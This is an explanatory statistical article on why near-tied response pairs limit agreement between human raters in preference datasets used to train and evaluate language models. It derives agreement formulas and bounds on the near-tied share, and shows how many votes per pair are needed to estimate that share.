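# How near-tied pairs limit agreement between preference raters

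## What is an agreement rate, and why is it p² + (1−p)²?

Preference comparison is a common way to measure how good an AI system's responses are. A rater reads a prompt (a question or an instruction to the system) and two responses to it, then votes for the better one. The prompt and its two responses form a *pair*. Raters often disagree, and people who publish such votes usually report the *agreement rate*, A, which is the chance that two different raters vote the same way on a randomly drawn pair. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses this definition and reports 81% agreement among its expert raters, excluding tie votes.

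Developers collect votes to train language models and to compare them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors compared responses, and the developers trained a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, to predict which response the contractors preferred. The developers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earned higher numbers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better response, and the votes are used to calculate each model's win rate.

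Both uses rest on assumptions about the votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists those behind the training use: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the votes recovers the true signal when people disagree. Some of the disagreement would remain even if every rater were perfectly careful, so an agreement rate between 70% and 80% doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, though these assumptions can make it look that way. A short calculation shows how much disagreement would remain.

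The calculation applies to *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one of the two responses. Other formats include a *tie option*, a third answer meaning that neither response is better. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls the format without ties strict preference and the format with ties weak preference. A *strength rating* also records how much better the preferred response is. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, has five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Agreement over three or more answers needs a different formula.

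### The preference probability

The *preference probability*, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn rater, on a given occasion, picks the first response of a pair. "First" labels one of the two responses, wherever it appears on the screen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the same setup, with p as the preference of the whole population and each vote as a random draw from it.

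p belongs to the pair and the pool of raters together. Two answers to a medical question might have p = 0.9 among doctors and p = 0.5 among everyone else, so a new pool can change the agreement rate without any change to the responses. The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A second group, hired through the same vendors but without the screening test, reached 77.3% (±1.3). The gap need not come from the raters alone, since the two groups may have judged different pairs, but it does show that a stricter selection of raters is no guarantee of higher agreement.

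*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses p for a different quantity, the chance that a random evaluator prefers system B to system A across many prompts. This p can equal one half because raters are evenly split on every pair, or because each system clearly wins on half the prompts. Two raters would agree about 50% of the time in the first case and nearly always in the second, so a win rate between systems cannot be used as p in what follows.

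### Two votes on one pair

Take one pair and two randomly drawn raters who vote independently. Both pick the first response with probability p × p. Both pick the second with probability (1−p) × (1−p). A forced choice leaves no other way to agree, so

A = p² + (1−p)² = 1 − 2p(1−p).

The right-hand form subtracts the probability of disagreement from 1. Two raters can disagree in two ways, since either one may pick the first response while the other picks the second, and each way has probability p(1−p). The derivation doesn't require the responses to be text, and the same expression appears in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), where people judged which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original.

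| Preference probability p | Agreement rate A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% |

A pair on which nine raters in ten favour the same response looks settled by most standards, and two raters still disagree about it 18% of the time. At the other end the column barely moves. Going from p = 0.5 to 0.6 adds two points of agreement, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds eighteen. The reason is easiest to see after a little rearranging:

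A = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The agreement rate depends on the square of p's distance from one half, so a small distance barely raises it above 50%. A pair is *near-tied* if its p is close to one half, which in the worked examples means between 0.4 and 0.6. Every pair in that range has an agreement rate between 50% and 52%. Lee shows that, near an even split, the information a single vote gives about which of two systems is better also grows with (p − ½)².

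Carelessness lowers agreement further unless the pair is exactly tied. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who considers a pair properly with probability η and flips a coin otherwise. Such an annotator picks the first response with probability ½ + η(p − ½), so two of them agree with probability ½ + 2η²(p − ½)². At p = 0.9, lowering η from 1 to 0.8 reduces agreement from 82% to about 70%. At p = ½, the term containing η is zero, so careful raters agree no more often than raters who flip coins. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that when most comparisons are close calls, diligent and careless annotators produce similar data, and an auditor needs many samples to tell them apart.

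The two votes can also come from different pools. If raters in one pool pick the first response with probability p and raters in the other pick it with probability q, a rater from one pool agrees with a rater from the other with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) uses this expression to score image metrics against human judgements and sets q = p to obtain the human reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2), but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4). The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise, but the formula also allows for a real difference. On a pair where 80% of researchers and 95% of hired raters prefer the same response, two researchers agree 68% of the time, and a researcher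 and a hired rater agree 77% of the time.

The p in the formula is the pool's probability, which nobody observes, and the share of votes in a small sample is a poor substitute. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives the example of three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible couples of raters agrees, so the agreement rate among them is 1/3. Putting the observed share of 2/3 into the formula gives 5/9, because the formula then also matches each rater with herself. Counting only couples of different raters gives the right answer on average, as long as the pair being judged has at least two votes. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for groups of raters, starts from this count (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

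The difference can matter for published numbers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* collected five votes on each test item and reports that humans are 73.9% consistent. If that figure was calculated by putting observed shares into the formula, a fifth of the pairs it counts are votes matched with themselves, and two different people would agree only about 67% of the time.

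### The average over a dataset

A dataset contains pairs with many different values of p. Its agreement rate is the average of the rates for the single pairs. With E for the average over pairs,

A = ½ + 2E[(p − ½)²].

Suppose raters split evenly on 40% of the pairs, and on the other 60% they favour one response with probability 0.95. The even pairs contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the dataset's agreement rate. The clear pairs have an agreement rate of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and contribute 0.6 × 0.905 = 0.543. The total is 74.3%, which is 16 points lower than the rate on the clear pairs alone. Closer supervision would not recover those points unless it changed p. If raters were unanimous on the clear pairs, the total would rise only to 80%.

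The formula has to be applied to each pair before averaging, not to the mean of p. In this example, the mean of p is 0.77 if the favoured response always counts as the first, and applying the formula to that mean gives 65%. If chance decides which response counts as first, half of the clear pairs have p = 0.05 instead of 0.95, the mean of p is 0.5, and the formula gives 50%. The true agreement rate is 74.3% in both cases, because a pair with p = 0.05 has the same agreement rate as one with p = 0.95.

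Published rates are similar. Besides the 72.6% above, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that hired raters agreed on 72% of shared comparisons in its training data. Many different mixtures of pairs average out to that figure, so we can't conclude from it that two fifths of those pairs were even splits.

Papers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. When response order is random and raters must choose one response, chance agreement is one half, so kappa is 2A − 1. The mixture above has a kappa of 0.49. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that people generally consider a kappa above 0.6 acceptable. A kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement, which raters in the example would only just reach if they were unanimous on every clear pair.

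### Agreement as a function of a score difference

Reward models produce scores, and the usual link from scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers the first response is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Only the difference d = r₁ − r₂ matters, because dividing through by e^r₁ gives the logistic function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The difference d is the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), which is also how *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* interprets a difference in reward. Substituting into the formula for agreement takes two steps. First, p(1−p) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh d), where cosh d is the average of e^d and e^(−d). Then

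A = 1 − 2p(1−p) = cosh d / (1 + cosh d).

Equal scores give 50%. In these units, a near-tied pair is one whose scores differ by less than about 0.41. A 90–10 split, which gives 82% agreement, corresponds to a difference of 2.2, and the 95–5 pairs of the mixture correspond to 2.9. For small differences d, A is roughly ½ + d²/8, so agreement is again nearly flat near an even split. Reward differences of 0.1 and 0.3 both barely raise the agreement between two raters above 50%.

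For a single pair, the model only restates p on another scale, since any p strictly between 0 and 1 has a matching d. It becomes a real assumption when there are three or more responses to one prompt. If the first response leads the second by 1 and the second leads the third by 1, the first must lead the third by 2, which means that 88% of raters prefer the first to the third. Actual raters may not fit this pattern, but the formula p² + (1−p)² holds for each pair either way.

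### What independence assumes

Multiplying p by p is valid only if the two votes on a given pair are independent, meaning that knowing one rater's vote doesn't help predict the other's beyond what p already tells us. Liu and colleagues make this assumption for an annotator and an expert, and consider it natural. The assumption allows individual raters to have firm preferences. If 70% of a large pool always choose one response and 30% always choose the other, the agreement rate is 58%, the same as if every rater chose the first response 70% of the time. The assumption also allows raters to share instructions. A guideline that tells everyone to put accuracy before style changes p, and the formula applies to the new p.

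The formula assumes that raters vote independently, which they don't if they confer. Suppose that on an evenly split pair, one rater copies the other's vote a fifth of the time and votes independently otherwise. Agreement rises from 50% to 60%, which independent raters would reach at p ≈ 0.72, even though the pool is still evenly divided. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. The discussed cases were not a random sample, so the jump to 95% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of discussion, but it does exceed agreement on even the easiest type of comparison. The project's hired raters also had a shared chat room where they could discuss difficult comparisons. These are probably the near-tied ones,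 so conferring is likely to raise agreement most on the pairs where independent raters would agree least.

A habit that raters share can also link their votes. Suppose raters all lean slightly towards the response shown first, and all see a given pair in the same order. If the lean raises the chance of picking the first response to ½ + b on an otherwise even pair, two raters agree with probability ½ + 2b². Randomising the order separately for each rater removes this link, and the lean then acts as noise that pulls p towards one half.

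The effect is small for human raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters preferred the response shown second 5.1 percentage points more often than the one shown first, though this may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which showed some pairs again with the responses swapped, raters kept their verdict more than 90% of the time on average. A gap of 5.1 points means b ≈ 0.026, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to agreement on an even pair. If the whole gap came from the 40% of pairs that are even in the mixture above, b would be about 0.064, which would still add less than one point. Position affects language models acting as judges much more. *Polyrating* (2024) estimates that a favourable position is worth about 38 rating points with a model as judge and about 3 with human raters.

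## How many near-tied pairs does a reported agreement rate imply?

Suppose a forced-choice dataset has an agreement rate of 73%, and someone wants to know its *near-tied share*, the fraction of its pairs that are near-tied. The answer could be anything from zero to 56%, because the rate fixes only the average squared distance of p from one half. Rearranging the formula for A gives

E[(p − ½)²] = (A − ½)/2,

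which is 0.115 for A = 73%.

### Three datasets with 73% agreement

In the simplest dataset with this rate, every pair is equally far from an even split. That distance is √0.115 ≈ 0.34, so in each pair 84% of raters prefer the same response, and no pair is near-tied.

A dataset made up only of unanimous pairs and exact ties can give the same rate. If raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, the agreement rate is 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

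Real values of p probably vary more smoothly than in either case. A common way to model this is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The symmetric version has one parameter, a. When a is large, most pairs have p near one half. When a = 1, all values of p are equally common, and when a is below 1, the pairs pile up near 0 and 1. The average squared distance from one half is 1/(4(2a + 1)), so

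A = ½ + 1/(2(2a + 1)) = (a + 1)/(2a + 1),

and solving for a gives

a = (1 − A)/(2A − 1).

For an agreement rate of A = 73%, a is 0.27/0.46 ≈ 0.59. About 14% of pairs then have p between 0.4 and 0.6, and at least 95% of raters favour the same response on about 24% of pairs.

A developer would want to treat these datasets differently. If p is 0.84 everywhere, each pair has a clear favourite, and more votes would reveal it. In the dataset of extremes, more votes on the tied pairs would never produce a favourite.

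In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) study the general version of this problem, in which someone flips many coins with unknown biases a few times each. Suppose each coin is flipped twice, and heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails each come up a quarter of the time. Almost every coin must then be fair, because a mixture of biased coins with the same overall balance would produce more matching flips. Similarly, when response order is random, a 50% agreement rate between raters implies that almost every pair is nearly tied. A rate of 100% is equally informative, since raters must then be unanimous on every pair.

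Rates in between are much less informative. Tian and colleagues show that t flips per coin can identify only the first t moments of the biases, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Each vote on a pair is like a coin flip, so two votes per pair give only the averages of p and p². With random response order, the average of p is always one half, and knowing the average of p² is equivalent to knowing A.

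They also prove that two distributions can share their first t moments and still be at least 1/(2t) apart, where distance is the average amount the values in one would have to move to match the other. With two votes per pair, 1/(2t) is 0.25. The dataset with p = 0.84 everywhere and the dataset of extremes are about 0.26 apart once response order is random. More votes on the same pairs would help tell these two datasets apart, but a million more pairs with two votes each would not.

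### Upper and lower bounds

We can still work out the largest near-tied share that a given rate allows. Let s be the share of pairs with p within δ of one half. Each of these pairs has an agreement rate of at most ½ + 2δ², and every other pair has a rate of at most 1. So

A ≤ s(½ + 2δ²) + (1 − s),

and therefore

s ≤ (1 − A)/(½ − 2δ²).

For near-tied pairs, δ = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.48. The bound is sharp, because a dataset reaches it when every near-tied pair has p equal to 0.4 or 0.6 and raters are unanimous on all the others.

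| Agreement rate A | Largest possible near-tied share | Near-tied share under a symmetric Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 30% |
| 63% | 77% | 25% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 17% |
| 73% | 56% | 14% |
| 80% | 42% | 10% |
| 90% | 21% | 4% |

The last column assumes a particular shape for the distribution of p, and the agreement rate can't confirm that shape. At 73% agreement, the estimate is 14% with this assumption, but without it we know only that at most 56% of pairs are near-tied.

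The definition of "near-tied" has less effect on the bound. At 73% agreement, at most 54% of pairs can be exact ties, at most 56% can have p between 0.4 and 0.6, and at most 64% can have p between 0.3 and 0.7.

The lower bound is usually zero. If A is above ½ + 2δ², every pair can have the same p, and that p lies outside the near-tied range. For δ = 0.1 the threshold is 52%. Below it, some pairs have to be near-tied, because pairs outside the range all have agreement rates above 52%. Near-tied pairs have rates of at least 50%, so

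A ≥ s × ½ + (1 − s)(½ + 2δ²),

which gives

s ≥ (½ + 2δ² − A)/(2δ²).

With δ = 0.1, an agreement rate of 51% means that at least half of the pairs are near-tied, and a rate of 50% means that all of them are. Few published rates are this low. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives 60% to 75% as the range that earlier work commonly reports. For forced-choice rates in that range, the share of near-tied pairs could be as low as zero. It can be at most 83% when the agreement rate is 60%, and at most 52% when the rate is 75%.

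These bounds describe a whole dataset, so they are also little help in telling which of two datasets has more near-tied pairs. A dataset with 80% agreement could be 42% near-tied, while one with 60% agreement could have no near-tied pairs if every pair had p ≈ 0.72.

### Sampling error

So far A has been the true agreement rate, which a published rate only estimates, often from a small subset of pairs that two people rated. With n doubly rated pairs, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n). For 200 pairs and an observed rate of 73%, this is 3.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 79%. The upper bound on the near-tied share then lies between about 44% and 69%.

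More pairs would shrink this uncertainty. Estimating an agreement rate of 73% to within one point requires roughly 7,600 doubly rated pairs, which also puts the upper bound on the near-tied share within about two points. The share itself could still be anywhere between zero and that bound.

Getting a lower bound above zero is also hard. Suppose raters agree on exactly half of the doubly rated pairs, as expected if every pair were tied. With 200 pairs, the interval around 50% runs from 43% to 57%, which includes the 52% threshold. Excluding that threshold takes about 2,400 pairs.

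The standard error above covers only the variation between pairs and votes, but a small group of raters may also be a poor sample of the pool. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for the emotional intelligence of language models, reports agreement on the better response separately for each two of its three annotators. The rates are 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6%, with a mean of 57.6%. Two particular people with different tastes can agree less than half the time, although the rate for randomly drawn raters is never below 50%. If the benchmark had used only the two annotators who agreed 49.1% of the time, a reader applying the bounds would have concluded that every pair was near-tied.

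### Reported rates

The bounds apply to a rate that comes from forced choices, covers all the votes and compares different raters with each other. The rate in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nearly meets these conditions. Experts with at least a master's degree read two long research reports that AI systems had written for the same query, and had to choose one. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

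We can check this rate against two other figures that Lv and colleagues report. Fleiss' kappa is 0.428, which is exactly 2 × 0.714 − 1. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. On the other 42.2% they split two to one, so one of the three pairings of experts agreed, and the overall rate should be 0.578 + 0.422/3 = 71.9%. The half-point difference may come from how the researchers averaged. It barely changes the upper bound, which is 60% with the lower rate and 59% with the higher one. The researchers used experts' reports of low confidence to flag pairs for re-annotation, which may have raised agreement a little.

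So the near-tied share is somewhere between zero and about 60%. The 95% interval for kappa is 0.412 to 0.444, which puts the upper bound between 58% and 61%. Lv and colleagues conclude that genuinely ambiguous samples account for most of their model's remaining error. They may be right, especially as they left out pairs with an obviously weak report, but the agreement rate is no evidence for it, because the experts would also agree 71.4% of the time if 83% of them preferred the same report on every pair.

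The same difficulty applies to their results by topic. Kappa is 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, which correspond to agreement rates of about 75% and 67%. Lv and colleagues describe topics like law as more verifiable and topics like the arts as inherently subjective. Up to 52% of the law pairs could be near-tied even if none of the arts pairs are, so the lower agreement on the arts doesn't show that they have more near-tied pairs, as one might naturally expect.

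*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports an unusually low rate. Its 288 raters were shown pairs of AI-written arguments for a total ban on single-use plastics and had to pick the more persuasive one. Each of the 50 pairs received about 58 votes on average. Two raters judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, so the near-tied share could be anywhere from zero to 92%.

The researchers also split the pairs into three groups by how far apart an AI judge had scored the two arguments. Agreement was 58.4% for pairs with a small score gap, 51.5% for a medium gap and 58.3% for a large gap. The medium group is below the 52% threshold, so at least a quarter of its 17 pairs must be near-tied if the rate is exact. This raises the lower bound for all 50 pairs from zero to 8.5%. A breakdown by group can therefore show that some pairs are near-tied when the overall rate cannot. People agreed about as often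 on the pairs with a small score gap as on those with a large one, so a judge's scores do not reliably identify pairs that are near-tied for people.

A figure this close to the threshold depends on how the researchers calculated it. The average majority in the medium group was 59.3% of the votes. Applying p² + (1−p)² to the observed shares would give at least 51.7%, because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. The reported 51.5% is lower, so it must come from comparing different raters, which is the correct method. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With about 58 votes on each of 17 pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 50.3% to 52.7%, so even here we can't rule out that the near-tied share is zero.

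The upper bound is most useful when agreement is very high. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captioned images better matched its caption. They agreed 95% of the time, so at most 10% of the pairs could be near-tied. The paper attributes the high agreement to large differences in quality between the captions.

The upper bound for forced choices doesn't hold when raters can also answer "tie", because agreement on the near-tied pairs would be 100% if everyone chose "tie" on them. The human annotators in Jin and colleagues' own test had this option, so their agreement rates of 76.7% to 80.0% on 300 pairs aren't comparable to forced-choice rates.

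*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of over 40,000 pairs. This kappa is weighted for a six-level scale and was calculated after the developers filtered the votes, so it can't be read as 2A − 1, which would give an agreement rate of 94.5% and a near-tied share of at most 11%. The developers collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three differed by more than two levels. Such filtering can produce perfect agreement even on an evenly split pair, because at least three of any five forced-choice votes must be the same.

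*Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark built on forced choices about similarity, reports disagreement as a mean within-pair variance of 0.1517. If this is an estimate of p(1−p), the agreement rate is 1 − 2 × 0.1517 ≈ 70%, and the near-tied share is at most 63%. A variance calculated directly from the observed shares of a few votes would be too small, because each vote is also compared with itself. With four votes per pair, correcting for this would lower the agreement rate to about 60% and raise the upper bound to 84%. Applying the bounds therefore requires knowing how many votes each pair received and which formula the researchers used.

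### Does 70% agreement mean poor raters?

Perfectly careful raters agree 70% of the time if, on every pair, about 82% of the pool prefers the same response. Carelessness can produce the same rate if everyone would agree on every pair after reading it properly, but each rater flips a coin 37% of the time.

Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about the raters or individual disagreements, not just an agreement rate. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and other mistakes from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experiences. Better procedures can remove the first kind, and the paper argues that researchers should record and analyse the second. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more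 than 30% of examples contained disagreement. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to annotation error alone, which is evidence against poor raters as the main cause in those datasets.

Screening raters also provides some evidence, though it can be weak. Lv and colleagues required their experts to match at least 80% of the reference answers on 20 practice pairs before starting. Someone who matches the reference answers only 70% of the time would still pass on a single attempt about a quarter of the time.

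### Does 70% agreement mean that 60% of pairs are coin flips?

If raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the share of tied pairs is 2(1 − A), where A is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 70% would then imply that 60% of pairs are tied. This estimate is too high if raters also disagree on pairs that aren't tied, because some of the disagreement then comes from those pairs.

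The implied share of coin flips falls considerably if raters are even slightly short of unanimous on the clear pairs. If 95% of raters favour the same response on those pairs, the share falls to 51%. At 90% it is 38%, at 85% it is 18%, and at about 82% it reaches zero. To estimate the share, a team would need to know the size of the majority on its clear pairs to within a few percentage points, which it can't determine from only two votes per pair.

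The votes in *STATe-of-Thoughts* can be used to test the coin-flip reading. Under that reading, 56.0% agreement means that 88% of the pairs are coin flips and the other 12% are unanimous. With about 58 votes per pair, a coin flip produces an average majority of about 55% by chance, so the average majority over all pairs would be about 61%. If all 50 pairs instead had the same p, about 0.67, the average majority would be about 67%. The reported average is 65.2%, so the actual pairs are somewhere between these two cases, and fewer than 88% of them are coin flips.

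## How many votes per pair are needed to find the near-tied share?

It takes at least four votes per pair to learn more about the near-tied share than the agreement rate already shows. Even four votes usually leave a wide range of possible shares, and narrowing it takes either many more votes or an assumption about how p varies between pairs.

### Why a third vote adds nothing

If it is arbitrary which response counts as the first, a 3–0 vote and a 0–3 vote are the same result. Two votes on a pair can then come out in two ways, 2–0 or 1–1, and so can three votes, 3–0 or 2–1. The chance that three raters are unanimous is

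p³ + (1−p)³ = 1 − 3p(1−p).

If each rater prefers the first response in a pair with probability p, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1−p), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1−p). Both depend only on p(1−p), which averages (1−A)/2 over a dataset with agreement rate A, so three raters are unanimous on a share (3A − 1)/2 of the pairs. At 73% agreement this share is 59.5%, whether every pair has p = 0.84 or the dataset mixes unanimous pairs with exact ties.

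Tian and colleagues found that t votes per pair determine only the first t moments of p, which leads to the same conclusion. When response order is random, the distribution of p is symmetric around one half, so each odd moment from the third onward follows from the moments before it. Five votes per pair therefore give no more information about the shape of the distribution than four.

A third vote makes the agreement rate more precise, because three votes allow three comparisons between raters instead of one. The three experts per pair in the study by Lv and colleagues helped only in this way.

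If the order of the responses isn't arbitrary, for example because the first always comes from a new system and the second from an old one, the average of p can differ from one half, which helps to estimate the near-tied share. Suppose the new system wins 84% of all votes and raters agree 73% of the time. Every pair must then have p ≈ 0.84, because any spread around that average would push agreement above 73%. In this case, two votes per pair are enough to show that no pair is near-tied.

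### What a fourth vote adds

Four votes can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. There are six ways to choose which two raters pick the first response, so an even split has probability 6p²(1−p)². This depends on the square of p(1−p), whose average the agreement rate doesn't fix. The three kinds of dataset with 73% agreement therefore produce different splits:

| Dataset with 73% agreement | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
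| Every pair has p = 0.84 | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| p follows a symmetric Beta distribution | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| 46% unanimous pairs, 54% exact ties | 53% | 27% | 20% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error of the share of 2–2 splits is between two and three points. That is small enough to tell 11% from 20%, but not to reliably tell either from 15%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is just over one point, which is small enough to tell all three datasets apart.

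The share of 2–2 splits, D, also gives a tighter upper bound on the near-tied share. Write v for p(1−p). A pair is near-tied if v is at least 0.24, since 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average of v is (1−A)/2 and the average of v² is D/6, so the variance of v is

σ² = D/6 − ((1−A)/2)².

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often a quantity can lie far above its average. Applied to v, it gives

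near-tied share ≤ σ² / (σ² + (0.24 − (1−A)/2)²).

At 73% agreement, the average of v is 0.135, and the agreement rate alone implies that at most 56% of pairs are near-tied. With four votes per pair, that limit falls to 24% if 13% of pairs split 2–2, or to 40% if 15.4% do, as the Beta distribution predicts.

The lower bound improves much less. It stays at zero until D passes 19.4%, because below that value the dataset could consist entirely of pairs outside the near-tied range. It then rises quickly to 54% at D = 20.25%, the largest value of D compatible with 73% agreement. Only a mixture of exact ties and unanimous pairs can produce that value of D.

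Like two votes, four are therefore most informative when D is at either end of its possible range. If D is 10.9%, no pair is near-tied, and if it is 20.25%, exactly 54% are. In the middle of the range, the near-tied share could be anything from zero to about 40%. A value of D well outside the range suggests that the votes aren't independent draws from one pool. This could happen if each pair received two votes from each of two groups with opposite tastes.

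### Estimating agreement from more than two votes

Suppose k of n raters pick the first response. The unbiased estimate of the pair's agreement rate is

[k(k−1) + (n−k)(n−k−1)] / [n(n−1)].

This is the share of two-rater combinations in which both raters voted the same way. Its average over pairs is an unbiased estimate of A even when pairs have different numbers of votes, provided the number doesn't depend on how the early votes came out. If a team requests extra votes only when the first two raters disagree, the estimate is biased.

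For four votes, the formula gives 1 for a 4–0 split, 1/2 for 3–1 and 1/3 for 2–2. The last value is lower than any real pair's agreement rate, which is never below one half. It is still right on average. An exact tie splits 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 with probabilities 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, and

0.125 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.5.

Someone who "corrected" the impossible value of 1/3 to 1/2 would get 56% for a dataset of exact ties.

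Tian and colleagues use the same approach to estimate higher moments. To estimate the average of pᵐ, they take every set of m votes on a pair and calculate the fraction of sets in which all m went the same specified way. The share of 2–2 splits can be estimated similarly from any number of votes above three, by finding the fraction of all sets of four votes that split evenly. For a pair with n votes this is

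C(k, 2) × C(n−k, 2) / C(n, 4),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m votes from n. A dataset with four votes on some pairs and ten on others can thus contribute all its votes to a single estimate of D.

### Why the raw splits mislead

Counting the pairs with vote shares between 40% and 60% gives a result that depends heavily on chance when each pair has few votes, because a pair's vote share can be far from its p. Four raters all agree on an exactly tied pair 12.5% of the time. Even with 25 votes, an exactly tied pair's vote share falls outside 40–60% about 23% of the time, and the vote share of a pair with p = 0.7 falls inside that range about 19% of the time.

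These errors don't cancel. Suppose every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, so that exactly 20% of pairs are near-tied and the agreement rate is 67%. Every possible number of votes for the first response, from 0 to n, is then equally likely, which makes the naive count easy to work out:

| Votes per pair | Votes for the first response that count as near-tied | Apparent near-tied share |
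|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | none | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 to 6 | 27% |
| 25 | 10 to 15 | 23% |
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 21% |

For the same dataset, the estimated share of near-tied pairs is zero with three votes per pair and a third with five. The estimate with four votes is correct, but only by coincidence, because most of the pairs that split 2–2 are not near-tied.

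In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train groups of reward models to match the fraction of annotators who prefer each response, and calculate the noise in the observed fractions. With n votes per pair, even a perfect prediction of every p would differ from the observed shares with a mean squared error equal to the average of p(1−p)/n. At 73% agreement and four votes per pair, this is 0.034, so a typical vote share is about 18 percentage points away from p.

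The same noise inflates the average size of the majority, a statistic that looks like a measure of consensus. If every pair were an exact tie, the majority would still average 75% of the votes with three raters and 69% with four. Halpern and colleagues report an average majority of 74% for HelpSteer2, which has about 3.5 annotations per pair, barely more than coin flips would give. For MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, they report 63%. This is below the 69% that coin flips would give, so the annotations can't all be plain forced choices. A likely explanation is that ties were counted as half a vote for each response. The same could be true of HelpSteer2, so neither figure should be used to estimate the near-tied share. A dataset of Reddit summaries has an average majority of 84% with 7.56 annotations per pair, where coin flips would give about 65%, so many of its pairs must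 have a real favourite.

### Fitting a distribution

The practical way to correct for this noise is to fit a distribution of p to all the splits at once. The simplest version is the *beta-binomial* model. It assumes that p follows a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter a and that the votes on each pair are independent. The chance that k of n raters pick the first response is then

C(n, k) × B(a + k, a + n − k) / B(a, a),

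where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes. The fit tries different values of a and keeps the one under which the observed splits are most probable. The area under the fitted curve between 0.4 and 0.6 is the estimated near-tied share. Resampling the pairs and repeating the fit gives a margin of error for the estimate, as long as the assumed shape is right.

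With two votes per pair, this only reproduces the formula a = (1 − A)/(2A − 1), so 73% agreement always gives a near-tied share of 14%. With four votes, the data can contradict the model. At 73% agreement, the model predicts that 15% of pairs split 2–2. If 20% do, no value of a fits both the agreement rate and the share of 2–2 splits, and the true near-tied share is probably much higher than 14%.

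The analyst can then add a second parameter, such as a separate group of exact ties alongside the Beta curve. Four votes per pair give only two independent numbers, so a model with two parameters will often fit them perfectly, and such a fit is no evidence for the model. Six votes per pair give a third number, which can be used to test the model.

A fitted distribution also improves the estimates for single pairs. The best estimate of p after k of n votes for the first response is (k + a)/(n + 2a), which lies between the observed share and one half. In an extreme case from Tian and colleagues, the flips of many coins show that nearly all are fair, so a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too. In the Beta dataset with 73% agreement, about 4% of the pairs that split 4–0 and only about a third of those that split 2–2 are near-tied. A developer who discarded every evenly split pair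 as a coin flip would mostly discard pairs with a clearer favourite.

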